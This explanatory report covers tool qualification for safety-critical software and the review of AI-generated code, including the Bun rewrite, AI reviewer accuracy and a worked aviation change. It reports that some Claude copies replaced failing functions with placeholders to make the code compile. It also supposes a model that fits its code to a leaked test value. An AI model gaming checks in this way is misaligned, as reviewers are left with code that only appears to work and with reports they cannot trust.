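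IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, classifies tools more simply, by what they produce. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the executable code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification and could miss a defect but not create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler or code generator, produces output that contributes to the executable code. For T3 tools, developers need evidence that the tool conforms to its specification, based on successful use, validation or both. If they can't get it, they need other measures to control the effects of the tool's failures. They also have to justify each new version, though they may reuse evidence from an older one if the new version is unlikely to contain significant new faults.

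### Checking one generator with another

Qualifying a generator at TQL-1 is so expensive that some developers would rather build two generators and compare their output. In the main arrangement that Pothon examines, a production generator writes the code that will run on the aircraft. A checking generator, built by another group, writes its own version from the same model, and a comparison program checks the two versions for differences. In a variant, the checking generator rebuilds the model from the production code.

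In principle, this saves a lot of work because the production generator needs no qualification when something else checks its output. The checking generator and the comparison program could miss an error in the aircraft's software but can't insert one, so Pothon classifies them together as TQL-5, even for Level A. That classification holds only if the applicant uses them solely to check source code, and the project still has to run all its own tests.

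The two generators must not be likely to make the same mistake. Pothon's conditions, partly taken from DO-330, are these:

- Neither tool can alter the other's output, especially if both run on the same computer.
- Different people develop the tools in separate projects, though they may work for the same company.
- The tools may also need to use different technical approaches, much as a student might check the solution to an equation by a second method.
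- The tools share no components, such as libraries. Even writing both in the same programming language may be too much, because they could inherit the same error from its compiler.

These conditions guard against shared parts better than shared ideas. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes. Two groups building generators from the same operational requirements could both read "at least 800" as "not below 800", and the comparison program would find no difference.

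Pothon objects that agreement between two versions does not meet DO-178C's objectives, because both could break the coding standard or run too slowly on the aircraft's processor. The operational requirements for the checking pair therefore have to list every kind of error it must detect. For example, one requirement could be that it shall report an error if the code for a given model element differs in any way from a given sequence. Tests then have to show that it detects these errors for every permitted element in every permitted combination. Writing all this may be harder than writing the requirements for a qualified generator.

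The approach has worked for generators of configuration files, whose contents people can define precisely in advance. For ordinary program code, projects usually combine several checking tools with manual review.

Aircraft designers may sometimes develop two dissimilar flight programs to Level B instead of one to Level A. Some developers hope that two code generators at TQL-2 could likewise replace one at TQL-1, but Pothon rejects the analogy. Two flight programs can protect against each other's failures because both are on the aircraft, but the aircraft would carry code from only one of the generators.

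Pothon sees the clearest gain for criterion 2 tools, where two dissimilar tools qualified at TQL-5 might replace one qualified at TQL-4 on Level A or B software. This would help applicants who want to use commercial tools whose vendors won't release their development records. For criterion 3 tools, Pothon sees no gain in principle, because unqualified tools earn no credit however many are used. Some projects have nevertheless won acceptance for two unqualified file-comparison programs.

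These are one specialist's views, reviewed by people from Airbus and the tool company AdaCore. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject but could not agree on a paper, so an applicant has to settle each case with the certification authority.

### A qualified generator

The best-known qualified generator is KCG, part of the modelling tool SCADE, which Airbus has used for flight-control software. Esterel Technologies, later part of Ansys, developed KCG, which turns models into C or Ada. The developer supplies the evidence for qualifying it at the strictest aviation level. Few companies could justify the cost of qualifying their own generator, but a vendor can spread that cost over many customers.

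The restricted modelling language makes this practical. Each operator in a SCADE model has a precise meaning, and the generated code avoids features that are hard to analyse, such as requesting memory while the program runs. The developers can therefore specify in advance what code each permitted construct should produce.

KCG's qualification covers only the source code it generates, which a compiler still has to translate. Aviation projects usually leave the compiler unqualified because they test the compiled program. SCADE's developer also sells sample C code that covers the constructs KCG can generate, so users can test whether their compiler handles them correctly.

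### Compilers with a mathematical proof

A proof can cover every input to a compiler, including those no tester thought of. In 1990, researchers studied how to build a compiler that was proved correct for Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory. According to their project page, *DeCCo*, they defined the meaning of the source and target languages mathematically, specified the compiler as a set of translation templates, and proved that its output always has the same meaning as its input. They first built a small prototype.

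CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria, applied the idea to most of the C language. Roughly, its theorem is that if a source program has a defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the assembly code behaves as the source allows. Leroy reported in 2009 that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines for the proof assistant Coq, of which 76% were proof. On his test programs, CompCert's code ran about 12% slower than code from the widely used compiler GCC with its usual optimisations.

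In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr put CompCert and other C compilers through an unusually severe test. Their program, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in their output. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once.

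CompCert also silently produced wrong code at first, but these errors came from a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover. The researchers found another bug, a mistaken assumption in its description of the PowerPC processor, which led CompCert to generate an instruction containing a number too large for its field. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction. After the developers fixed the bugs, Csmith found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time. CompCert had none of the optimisation errors that Csmith had found in all the other compilers.

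"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers", the paper on Csmith, also reports no case in which most of the compilers gave the same wrong answer. This is a much better result than Knight and Leveson's, perhaps because many compiler bugs are slips in complicated optimisations that each team writes differently. Comparing tools may therefore catch such slips better than it catches misunderstandings of a requirement.

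The CompCert compiler, the strongest example of a tool that people can trust, still relies partly on checking output. It uses an unproved algorithm to decide which values to keep in the processor's fast registers, then runs a proved checker that rejects any unsafe assignment. Checking an assignment is simpler than proving that the algorithm always finds a safe one.

Industrial users still have to qualify CompCert. The engine maker MTU did so for software that controls emergency diesel generators at nuclear power stations. CompCert's proof supplied part of the evidence, but it covers compilation only as far as assembly code, so a separate tool checks the remaining steps by comparing the assembly code with the final executable.

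### Sizewell B

At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's east coast, engineers checked the compiler's output for one program. The station has two protection systems of different design, each able to shut down the reactor. Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, explain that each system has four channels and acts when two agree. The primary system runs on computers and must respond to every fault the station's design allows for. Its software, supplied by Westinghouse, had roughly 100,000 lines, almost four times as much as both Darlington shutdown systems.

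In a written answer published in Hansard as *Sizewell B*, the government told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the software in the station's primary system to operate until Nuclear Electric, the operator, had made an acceptable safety case. The government added that the secondary system does not use computers. A mistake in the software or the compiler therefore could not disable both systems.

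*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how an outside company, TA Consultancy Services, analysed the finished source code with a toolset called MALPAS. MALPAS came from the same defence laboratory that commissioned the compiler study, and it analyses programs in its own intermediate language. Analysts state the conditions that must be true before and after each procedure, and the tool works out whether the code satisfies them. For `check_speed`, one condition might be that any speed it returns lies between 800 and 6,000. The hand-written version from earlier would fail because it can return NaN. At Darlington, people had made such comparisons mostly by hand.

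That analysis could not show that the reactor's computers would run the program the analysts had read. The processors read machine code from PROMs, memory chips that hold a fixed program, and a compiler error could have made that code differ from the source. In *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents*, Pavey and Winsborrow (1993) presented a largely automated method for showing that the two were equivalent. They worked for Nuclear Electric, the customer, which was checking its supplier's product.

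In principle, engineers making a comparison of this kind start from the contents of the chips, work out what the machine instructions do, and check that against the meaning of the source code. They can find mistakes introduced by the compiler, by another tool or during the loading of the chips. But the result is valid only for that exact program, so after any change to the code they have to repeat the comparison for the parts affected, whereas a proof about a compiler applies to every program it compiles.

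After Sizewell B began supplying electricity in 1995, British nuclear assessors still regarded one failure in 10,000 demands as the best that anyone could justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system, however good the evidence. Analysts also used MALPAS on reactor protection software at Temelín in the Czech Republic. In April 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the job of independently assessing the protection software for two reactors at Hinkley Point C, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020). Atkins must finish the work before anyone loads fuel. It planned to begin with a trial analysis and expected the job to become the largest formal proof ever completed with MALPAS. Atkins has exclusive rights to use the toolset, so a second company could not easily repeat the analysis with the same tool.

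### Why language models fit the scheme badly

A language model that writes airborne code is a criterion 1 tool, because its output becomes part of the product. An applicant would have to qualify the model at TQL-1 to use its Level A code without the usual source code checks.

The applicant would first need complete operational requirements. For a conventional generator, these can specify the code for each permitted model element. A language model accepts any English sentence, and nobody can list the correct code for all of them. To test a requirement such as "the code shall do what the request means", someone would have to decide what each request means and whether the code does it, which is the same work as reviewing the code.

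Tests of a language model also support weaker conclusions than tests of a conventional generator. A conventional generator that translates one range check correctly will probably translate the next one correctly, because it applies the same rule. A language model has no such fixed rule, so it might handle "reject speeds outside 800 to 6,000" correctly but treat "speeds must stay within 800 to 6,000" as an instruction to replace out-of-range speeds with the nearest limit. Testers therefore can't safely assume that a few requests represent a whole class.

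Coverage measures are of little use to reviewers, because most of the model's behaviour comes from learned numbers and not from separate branches of program code. A single request may run nearly all of the code that does the calculations, but reviewers can infer almost nothing from this about how the model will respond to the next request.

Varying output is a simpler problem. DO-178B allowed qualification only for tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Language models usually choose among likely continuations at random, so they can answer the same request differently each time. An operator can make the output repeatable by turning off the random choice and controlling the hardware and software closely enough. But repeatable output can still be wrong, and a small change in the wording of a request may produce quite different code.

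AI vendors often replace their models within months, and a new model may behave differently on any request, not just in the areas the vendor meant to improve. An applicant would therefore struggle to show which of the old tests were still valid. Keeping a private copy of one model would solve this, but the applicant would have to do without later improvements.

No one appears to have published a detailed case for qualifying a general-purpose language model at TQL-1. The most plausible attempt would use a frozen model, a small fixed input language and a narrow class of programs. The applicant would still have to explain why a conventional generator could not do the job, because an input language precise enough for complete requirements is usually precise enough for fixed translation rules.

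It is easier to argue that a language model needs no qualification. DO-178C already allows an unqualified generator if the project verifies its output, and ISO 26262 puts a tool at TCL1 if later checks would almost certainly catch its mistakes. A project could also have a language model draft the SCADE model, then generate the code from it with KCG. People would still have to review the draft against the requirements, but they could skip a separate review of the source code because KCG is qualified.

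In principle, a language model is easier to qualify as a checker than as a generator. If it only looks for errors in source code, it falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5, which requires nothing about how the vendor built or trained it. The applicant still has to state which errors the model will detect and show that it detects them. This may be possible for a narrow list of errors, but it is difficult for "any failure to meet the requirement". Without that evidence, by Pothon's arithmetic, approval from five unqualified models would replace no more of the required review than approval from one.

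## How well people and models review AI-generated code

Language models now write most of the new code at some of the companies that develop them. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026. Google put its share at 75% in April. Both companies sell coding models and calculated these figures themselves, and neither figure measures how closely anyone read the code.

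### Review at a company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' main estimate, AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times, and changes across the whole company account for the rest. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

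The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI:

| Measure | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
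| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The changes also became larger and more numerous, so reviewers would probably have found more to comment on if they had stayed as attentive, although an approval without comment can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

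Review is also becoming less thorough elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. By June 2026, people wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The figure was 46% for pull requests with no detectable AI use, so reviewers are commenting less on both kinds. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review.

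Studies differ on whether AI-written changes get through review faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged sooner on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. At He's company, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than similar-sized ones by the same developer in the same month. Part of the difference between these results may be that people give some agents simpler tasks. Only He and colleagues tried to account for the developer and the size of the change.

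### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. At He's company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as AI use grew. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers consider essentially flat. If AI had filled the product with obvious faults, developers would have had to undo far more changes, so the figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

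Reverts are much weaker evidence about hidden defects. For example, the version of `check_speed` that returns NaN when a sensor cable breaks may work correctly for years before that happens, so nobody has a reason to revert it. Whoever discovers the problem will probably add the missing test and leave the rest of the change in place, so the defect will appear in the records as a bug fix, not a revert.

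The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts grows. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers made 1.4 times as many reverts but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They also made 2.6 times as many bug fixes, a larger increase than for pull requests as a whole. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. However, they found no difference between how often developers followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes and how often they followed them with new features over the next one or two weeks.

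The merge rate tells us even less. If reviewers became so lenient that they approved everything, it would rise to 100%.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case where people could not have read all the code in time. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Sumner, used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days.

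The original contained 535,496 lines, excluding comments. At the 150 lines an hour that Fagan recommended for inspecting systems code, an inspection team would need about 3,570 hours to read it, or about three and a half years of working days with his limit of two two-hour sessions a day. This is an underestimate, because the translation added 1,009,272 lines. At their fastest, the models wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take almost nine hours to read at Fagan's rate.

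Sumner relied mainly on other checks:

- At least two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Their instructions were to find reasons why the code was wrong.
- The new program had to pass Bun's existing tests on all six supported platforms. On one version of Linux, that meant more than 60,000 tests containing about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped any.
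- The Rust compiler rejects many mistakes in handling memory that the Zig compiler accepts.
- Sumner read much of the new code beside the old, and checked that the AI reviewers were noticing differences between the two.

The AI reviewers found some subtle faults. In one case, the new code handed a block of memory to a library that would release it later, but then released the same block itself. Sumner also had to correct the process. When told to make the code compile, some copies of Claude replaced the troublesome functions with placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

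After all this, the translation still introduced 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its brackets, but Rust removes everything inside a `debug_assert!` from release builds. One translated line had a necessary step inside those brackets, so the step ran in development but not in the released product. To a reader comparing the two versions line by line, they would have seemed to match perfectly.

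Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model, and the figure of 19 includes only the regressions that somebody noticed. The job was also unusually easy to check, because the old program defined the correct behaviour and the tests existed before the new code. A new feature has no older version to compare it with, and the model that writes the feature often writes its tests too. Bun is also not safety-critical, so its team could release a test version and ask users to report problems.

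### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied people who supervise automatic systems long before language models could write code. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and distinguished two related problems. Complacency means checking a usually reliable system too rarely, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias means relying on a system's advice in place of one's own judgement. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, or to follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

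A code reviewer could easily miss a problem that an AI tool didn't flag, or accept a wrong suggestion from it. If the tool marks the new `check_speed` as safe and the reviewer has nine more changes to approve, the reviewer may skip the sensor documentation and never consider NaN. If the tool instead suggests an incorrect fix that replaces invalid speeds with the nearest limit, the reviewer may accept it without checking the requirement. The company in He's study had both conditions that encourage these errors, a heavier workload and an automatic reviewer on most changes.

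This prediction is reasonable but has had little testing on code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws on research in pathology and industrial control, and acknowledges that applying the industrial findings to code review is an analogy. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in people who review AI-written pull requests.

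### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code

Researchers have done more experiments on how people react to an AI label than on whether they find defects in the code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four short pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly told them that the author was junior or senior and had or had not used AI.

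The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. The junior label lowered their ratings of both code and author. Butler and colleagues contrast the AI label result with an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came from reviewers who did not use AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code, so familiarity with AI may explain the difference. Some participants may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short description of the change.

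The result is reassuring for programmers who disclose that they used AI, but it doesn't show how well the engineers reviewed the code. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, and Butler and colleagues don't report how many the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments even on faulty code, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at complex passages when the code was labelled as AI-generated. Their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the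 researchers interpret as equally thorough reading.

The extra time may have helped, since an earlier eye-tracking study found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more of its bugs. But Khojah and colleagues planted faults mainly to make the task realistic, and did not score participants on finding them. The label also highlighted the code and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it, so it may have attracted attention for reasons other than the mention of AI.

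*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised company trial from late 2024 that also measured time instead of defects. An AI tool wrote a patch in response to each reviewer's comment. Reviewers who were shown the patches spent 5.5% longer looking at a change, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The team treated this as a problem and removed the slowdown by hiding the patches from reviewers unless they chose to open them. In safety-critical work, the extra time might be worth keeping, since reviewers spent it checking code that a model had written.

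None of these three experiments tested how a model's explanation of its own code affects reviewers. Khojah's participants saw prompts, and 14 of the 32 used them, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. A prompt is useful because it records what somebody asked for, whereas an explanation written afterwards may only repeat the model's misunderstanding.

### Deciding where to look carefully

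Reviewers who can't read everything closely need to know which parts deserve the most attention. If a colleague they know wrote the code, they can go by that person's strengths and weaknesses, or ask which parts the person was unsure about. A model may have had little basis for what it wrote in one file and a solid basis in another, but it presents both with the same confidence.

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of reviewing AI-written code as a problem of "trust calibration", or matching the effort spent on each part of a change to that part's risk. The researchers held a workshop with 17 practitioners who had reviewed AI-written changes that each spanned several files. The participants wrote down 64 difficulties, sorted them into groups and voted on which groups were dangerous. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes.

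Seven of the participants returned to help design a review tool with three levels:

1. **Overview.** The reviewer sees diagrams of the change and a guided explanation of it.
2. **Files.** The tool marks files and lines as riskier if people have rarely changed them before. A second AI model, the "judge", gives red, yellow or green verdicts on matters such as bugs and security.
3. **Chunks.** The tool splits the change into the smallest groups of edits that still compile and pass the tests, and links each group to the relevant part of the prompt.

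The researchers then showed a video of a prototype in an online survey. They received 97 responses but discarded 54 that appeared to have been written by language models. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 67% thought the tool would help them judge how far to trust AI-written code, and 63% expected it to reduce their overall effort. About a third of them had attended one of the earlier workshops. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, took part in the research.

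The surveyed reviewers liked the idea, but nobody used the tool to look for defects. Reviewers who spend less effort may be concentrating on the right places or just trusting the green lights. Heander and colleagues recognise that the judge has the same weaknesses as the model it judges, and want it to direct reviewers' attention rather than decide for them.

The researchers may also have made trust too central. When they sorted the workshop notes by topic, broken code came up 13 times, code that did not do what the person intended came up eight times, and lack of trust came up five times. They set the first two aside as matters for the model that generates the code, but a review of safety-critical software is supposed to catch those problems.

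### How accurate AI reviewers are

AI tools already do a large share of code review. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, says its Copilot tool does more than one in five reviews on the platform (cited by Heander and colleagues). Usage figures like this are much easier to find than good measurements of accuracy.

An AI reviewer's accuracy depends on the share of defects it finds (its detection rate) and the share of correct changes it wrongly flags (its false-alarm rate). Suppose 50 out of 1,000 changes contain a defect, and a reviewer flags 80% of those and 10% of the correct changes. It will give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings will be right, and people may start to ignore them. It will also miss ten defects, and a human reviewer may check those changes less carefully because the tool didn't flag them.

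*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) measured detection with sets of five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. The first set contained textbook boundary mistakes, such as a search loop that stopped too early or a wrong rule for leap years. Claude found all five every time. In later sets, the correct behaviour depended on a convention of the field. Detection ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the function and on which of four AI tools did the review. The functions in these later sets whose bugs Claude always found contained some clue in the code. Where the code looked sensible and nothing in it revealed the convention, Claude had no way to recognise the mistake.

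A reviewer who sees only the code of `check_speed` can't tell that `speed <= 800` is wrong, because a different engine might well need to exclude 800. An AI reviewer will probably recognise the range check and may ask about NaN, a common problem in any program, but it can't tell whether 800 is valid without the requirement. This suggests that an AI reviewer's detection rate depends heavily on what it receives with the code, so a single figure for "AI review" is not very informative.

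Five functions per set are too few to estimate rates precisely, and newer models may do better on the harder sets. Every function contained a bug, so the experiments could not measure how often the reviewers would reject a correct function. Any useful measurement for a safety project would need to include plenty of correct code.

Running several AI reviews may catch more defects than running one. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that one AI review session covered 57% of the defects in five of the project's own files, while a panel of three AI "personas" in separate sessions covered 84%. This is weak evidence, because the method's developers tested it on a handful of items they had chosen themselves. The panel also had more chances to find each defect, so the different personas may have contributed little to the gain. Several copies of one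 model would tend to make the same mistakes.

Project records can't easily replace such tests. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that Copilot review was associated with a merge rate about 4% higher for human-written pull requests and about 21% lower for bot-written ones. The study treats merging as a sign of quality, but an AI reviewer that approved everything might also speed up merging. The wording of a change's description can sway AI reviewers too.

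### A checker that preferred generated code

False alarms can also distort comparisons between people and models. Zinovyeva and colleagues, from Amazon and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, encountered this problem with their assistant for car software, which has three tools. "Generate" writes a function from its requirement and other documents, "edit" changes existing code, and "verify" checks code against rules based on AUMOVIO's practice and on industry standards. The AI model can run "verify" itself, but developers can also run it at any time on any code, including their own.

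The researchers took 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production software, had five versions of the assistant write each function again, and counted how often the generated and original code broke the rules. Lower numbers are better:

| Average violations per function | Generated code, best to worst version | Production code written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rules, C | 1.22 to 1.80 | 2.45 |
| Architecture rules, C | 0.54 to 1.84 | 2.20 |
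| Coding rules, C++ | 1.25 to 2.88 | 0.84 |
| Architecture rules, C++ | 0.02 to 0.24 | 0.06 |

The researchers looked at the functions to see why every version of the assistant had scored better than AUMOVIO's engineers in C. C programs often pass data by giving its address in memory, and following an invalid address can crash the program. The generated functions tested their addresses at the start, whether or not they needed to. The engineers often left the test out because another part of the program had already made sure the address was valid.

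The checker searched for patterns of text and could not follow the program from one function to another, so it counted each missing test as a violation. Some of the violations it reported in the engineers' code were therefore false alarms. The extra tests in the generated code take up memory and make it harder to predict how long the program will run. The C++ coding rules dealt more with the company's own conventions, and the engineers scored better on them than every version of the assistant.

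One of the study's examples is a function that checks whether an engine's speed is between 800 and 6,000 rpm. It begins by testing two addresses, which counts in its favor with the checker. A version with the upper limit mistyped as 60,000 would contain the same address tests, and the evaluation would not have exposed the error. The researchers did not check whether the generated functions met their requirements or even compiled.

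Nine AUMOVIO developers also tried the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. In the survey afterwards, "verify" got four votes as the most-used tool, only one more than "generate" or "edit". The researchers kept no record of actual use. The more informative finding is that developers also ran "verify" on human-written code, which suggests that they valued a check they could control.

The developers were less impressed by the generated code than the checker's scores might suggest. Of the nine, one said it always conformed to the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. Zinovyeva and colleagues still consider the checker useful as a quick filter before developers save their changes to the shared code, but say production work needs established analysis tools and review by qualified engineers.

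## Applying independent verification to AI-generated changes

An AI-generated change is one that a language model wrote wholly or mostly. It has to meet the same DO-178C objectives as any other change, because those objectives apply to the software regardless of who wrote it. But engineers developed their practices for meeting them around human authors, who write slowly, can usually explain what they were trying to do and earn a reputation over time.

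### Practices that carry over

Settling the requirement before coding starts is at least as important with a model as with a programmer. If it is unclear what "reject" means, a programmer can ask, while a model may either return a question or generate all its code from one possible meaning. The reviewer needs a written requirement to compare the code with, and the prompt is a poor substitute unless someone who knows the engine has checked it.

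Writing such requirements takes a lot of work. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a research system that checks AI-written control programs with formal proofs. They wrote 23 to 81 requirements for each program, about one for every 8 to 12 lines of the finished code.

DO-178C's separation of coder and tester at its stricter levels also carries over to AI-generated changes. A second session of the same model is a weak substitute for a separate tester because it has the same tendencies. Hiding the tests from the model that writes the code also makes sense. *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes a process in which a model writes C++ for a car's adaptive cruise control and revises it until it passes static checks, unit tests and simulated driving. The process withholds the details of failed unit tests so that the model does not fit its code to them. If the model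 were given the details of a failed test at 6,001 rpm, it could simply add a line that rejects exactly that value.

Traceability is easier than before, since a model can record links between requirements and code as it works. In FORGE, the model lists which requirement each class, method and field implements, and a program then looks for requirements without code and code without requirements. But the program doesn't verify that the links are correct. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their check finds missing implementations but not incorrect ones, so a `check_speed` based on a misreading of "reject" would pass if it were linked to the right requirement.

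Limits on the size of a change keep it small enough for the reviewer to hold in working memory, which matters just as much when a model wrote the code. These limits may even be easier to enforce with a model, because it can split up its work in minutes and asking it to do so causes no resentment. With FORGE's prompts, the model builds a program in layers, starting with the overall structure and an empty skeleton, and a developer reviews each layer before the model starts the next.

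Using AI to write a change does not alter the criticality level, because the level depends on the harm a failure could do. A model asked to fix a dashboard display may also edit a function that the emergency shutdown uses. A team can guard against this by listing the files that a change is allowed to edit and rejecting any change that edits others.

DO-178C lets the author of Level C code verify it alone, so at least one person has thought about the code. If a model writes the code and the person who prompted it approves it after a glance, nobody has thought about it. It therefore makes sense to require at least one person to read AI-generated Level C code properly. At Levels A and B, the cautious course is to treat whoever prompted the model as the developer and have someone else verify the code.

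### Practices that need changing

Reviewers of human-written code often ask the author what a change is for. They can ask a model too, but it generates a new answer from the code and the conversation so far. That answer may sound convincing without matching what led the model to write the code that way.

It is more useful to ask the model questions whose answers the reviewer can check. A text search will confirm or refute the answer to "Which functions read this sensor?", but the model may answer "Why did you choose this limit?" with a plausible story. The team should also keep the prompt and any documents it gave the model, because they show what information the model had. FORGE's last prompt asks the model to list any default values it invented and any ambiguities it noticed. This list is a good place to start reading, but the model may have invented values even if the list is empty.

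Rules about corrections should also be stricter. Fagan required a new inspection only if the corrections changed more than 5% of the material. A person who corrects one line usually leaves the rest unchanged, but a model may rewrite the whole function. The team should compare every new version with the one the reviewer read, and run all the checks again. In FORGE's 15 main runs, no correction made a program fail a check it had already passed. This is encouraging, but the programs were small and had a rigid structure.

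### Trust in a known author

A colleague who has handled NaN correctly for ten years will probably do so again, so reviewers can spend less time checking NaN handling in that colleague's changes. A model's good record is a weaker guide, because the model's output varies with the wording of a request and the vendor may soon replace the model. These problems also undermine the argument that a tool can be trusted because it has been used successfully before, which some standards accept for conventional tools.

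A team can use its past detection rate to estimate how many errors remain only while the mix of errors is stable. If a new AI model makes fewer obvious mistakes but just as many subtle ones, reviewers will find fewer errors, and the team will underestimate how many remain.

Records of a model's mistakes are still worth keeping because they can help a team decide where reviewers should look more closely. The team should be slow to use them to justify less careful review anywhere.

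### One change, from requirement to release

Suppose the engine controller is Level B aircraft software, and the team wants a model to lower the limit in `check_speed` so that the engine can idle at 750 rpm.

An engine specialist decides that 700 rpm is the lowest speed the controller should accept. A systems engineer writes the new requirement, searches for everything else that uses the old limit, and finds the monitor that puts the engine into emergency mode below 800 rpm. A safety engineer confirms that 700 rpm is safe for the monitor too, so both requirements change. Another person checks both new requirements before anyone prompts the model.

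A tester then works out the expected results from the requirements alone. The tests cover 699, 700, 6,000 and 6,001 rpm, NaN from a broken cable, and the complete controller idling at 750 rpm, which must not trigger the emergency mode. The tester stores the tests where the model can't read them.

A programmer gives the model both requirements, the sensor documentation and the coding rules, and allows it to change two files. The model lowers both limits correctly, but it also tidies `check_speed` and removes its existing check for NaN. The code compiles and the static analysis tool reports no problems. The tester's NaN case fails, and the programmer asks the model to look again at how the function handles invalid readings.

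The second version passes every test. A tool confirms that the tests have run every statement and taken every decision both ways. A reviewer who had no part in the prompting writes down the expected results, then reads both functions and the code that calls them. The reviewer notices that the model has made the code read the sensor a second time before reporting a fault. The requirements don't include this second reading, and it delays the report. The reviewer blocks the change, the model removes the extra reading, and all the checks run again.

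The reviewer forms an opinion before reading the model's explanation and the comments of an AI reviewer from another vendor. A colleague who maintains the monitor also reads the final version. A failed test, a line of code without a matching requirement, an unresolved finding or any edit made after approval would stop the release. Quality assurance staff confirm that these steps took place.

The team records the requirements, the tests, the exact code that the reviewers approved, who read it, what they found and how the team resolved it. It also records the model's version, the prompt and the documents supplied. If code generated by that version later turns out to mishandle NaN values regularly, the team can find every other change generated by the same version.

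The steps do not all have equal support:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A second person checks the requirements | Required by DO-178C at Level B |
| Someone searches for other uses of the old limit | Argued for, with some support from an experiment on prompting reviewers |
| Someone other than the coder writes the tests for the low-level requirements | Required at Level B |
| The model cannot see the tests | Argued for |
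| The tests cover every statement and decision | Required at Level B |
| A person other than the developer, or a qualified tool, compares the code with its requirements | Required at Level B |
| The team both reads and tests the code | Required at Level B and supported by experiments |
| The change is small | Supported by experiment |
| The reviewer writes down expected results first and reads the model's explanation last | Argued for |
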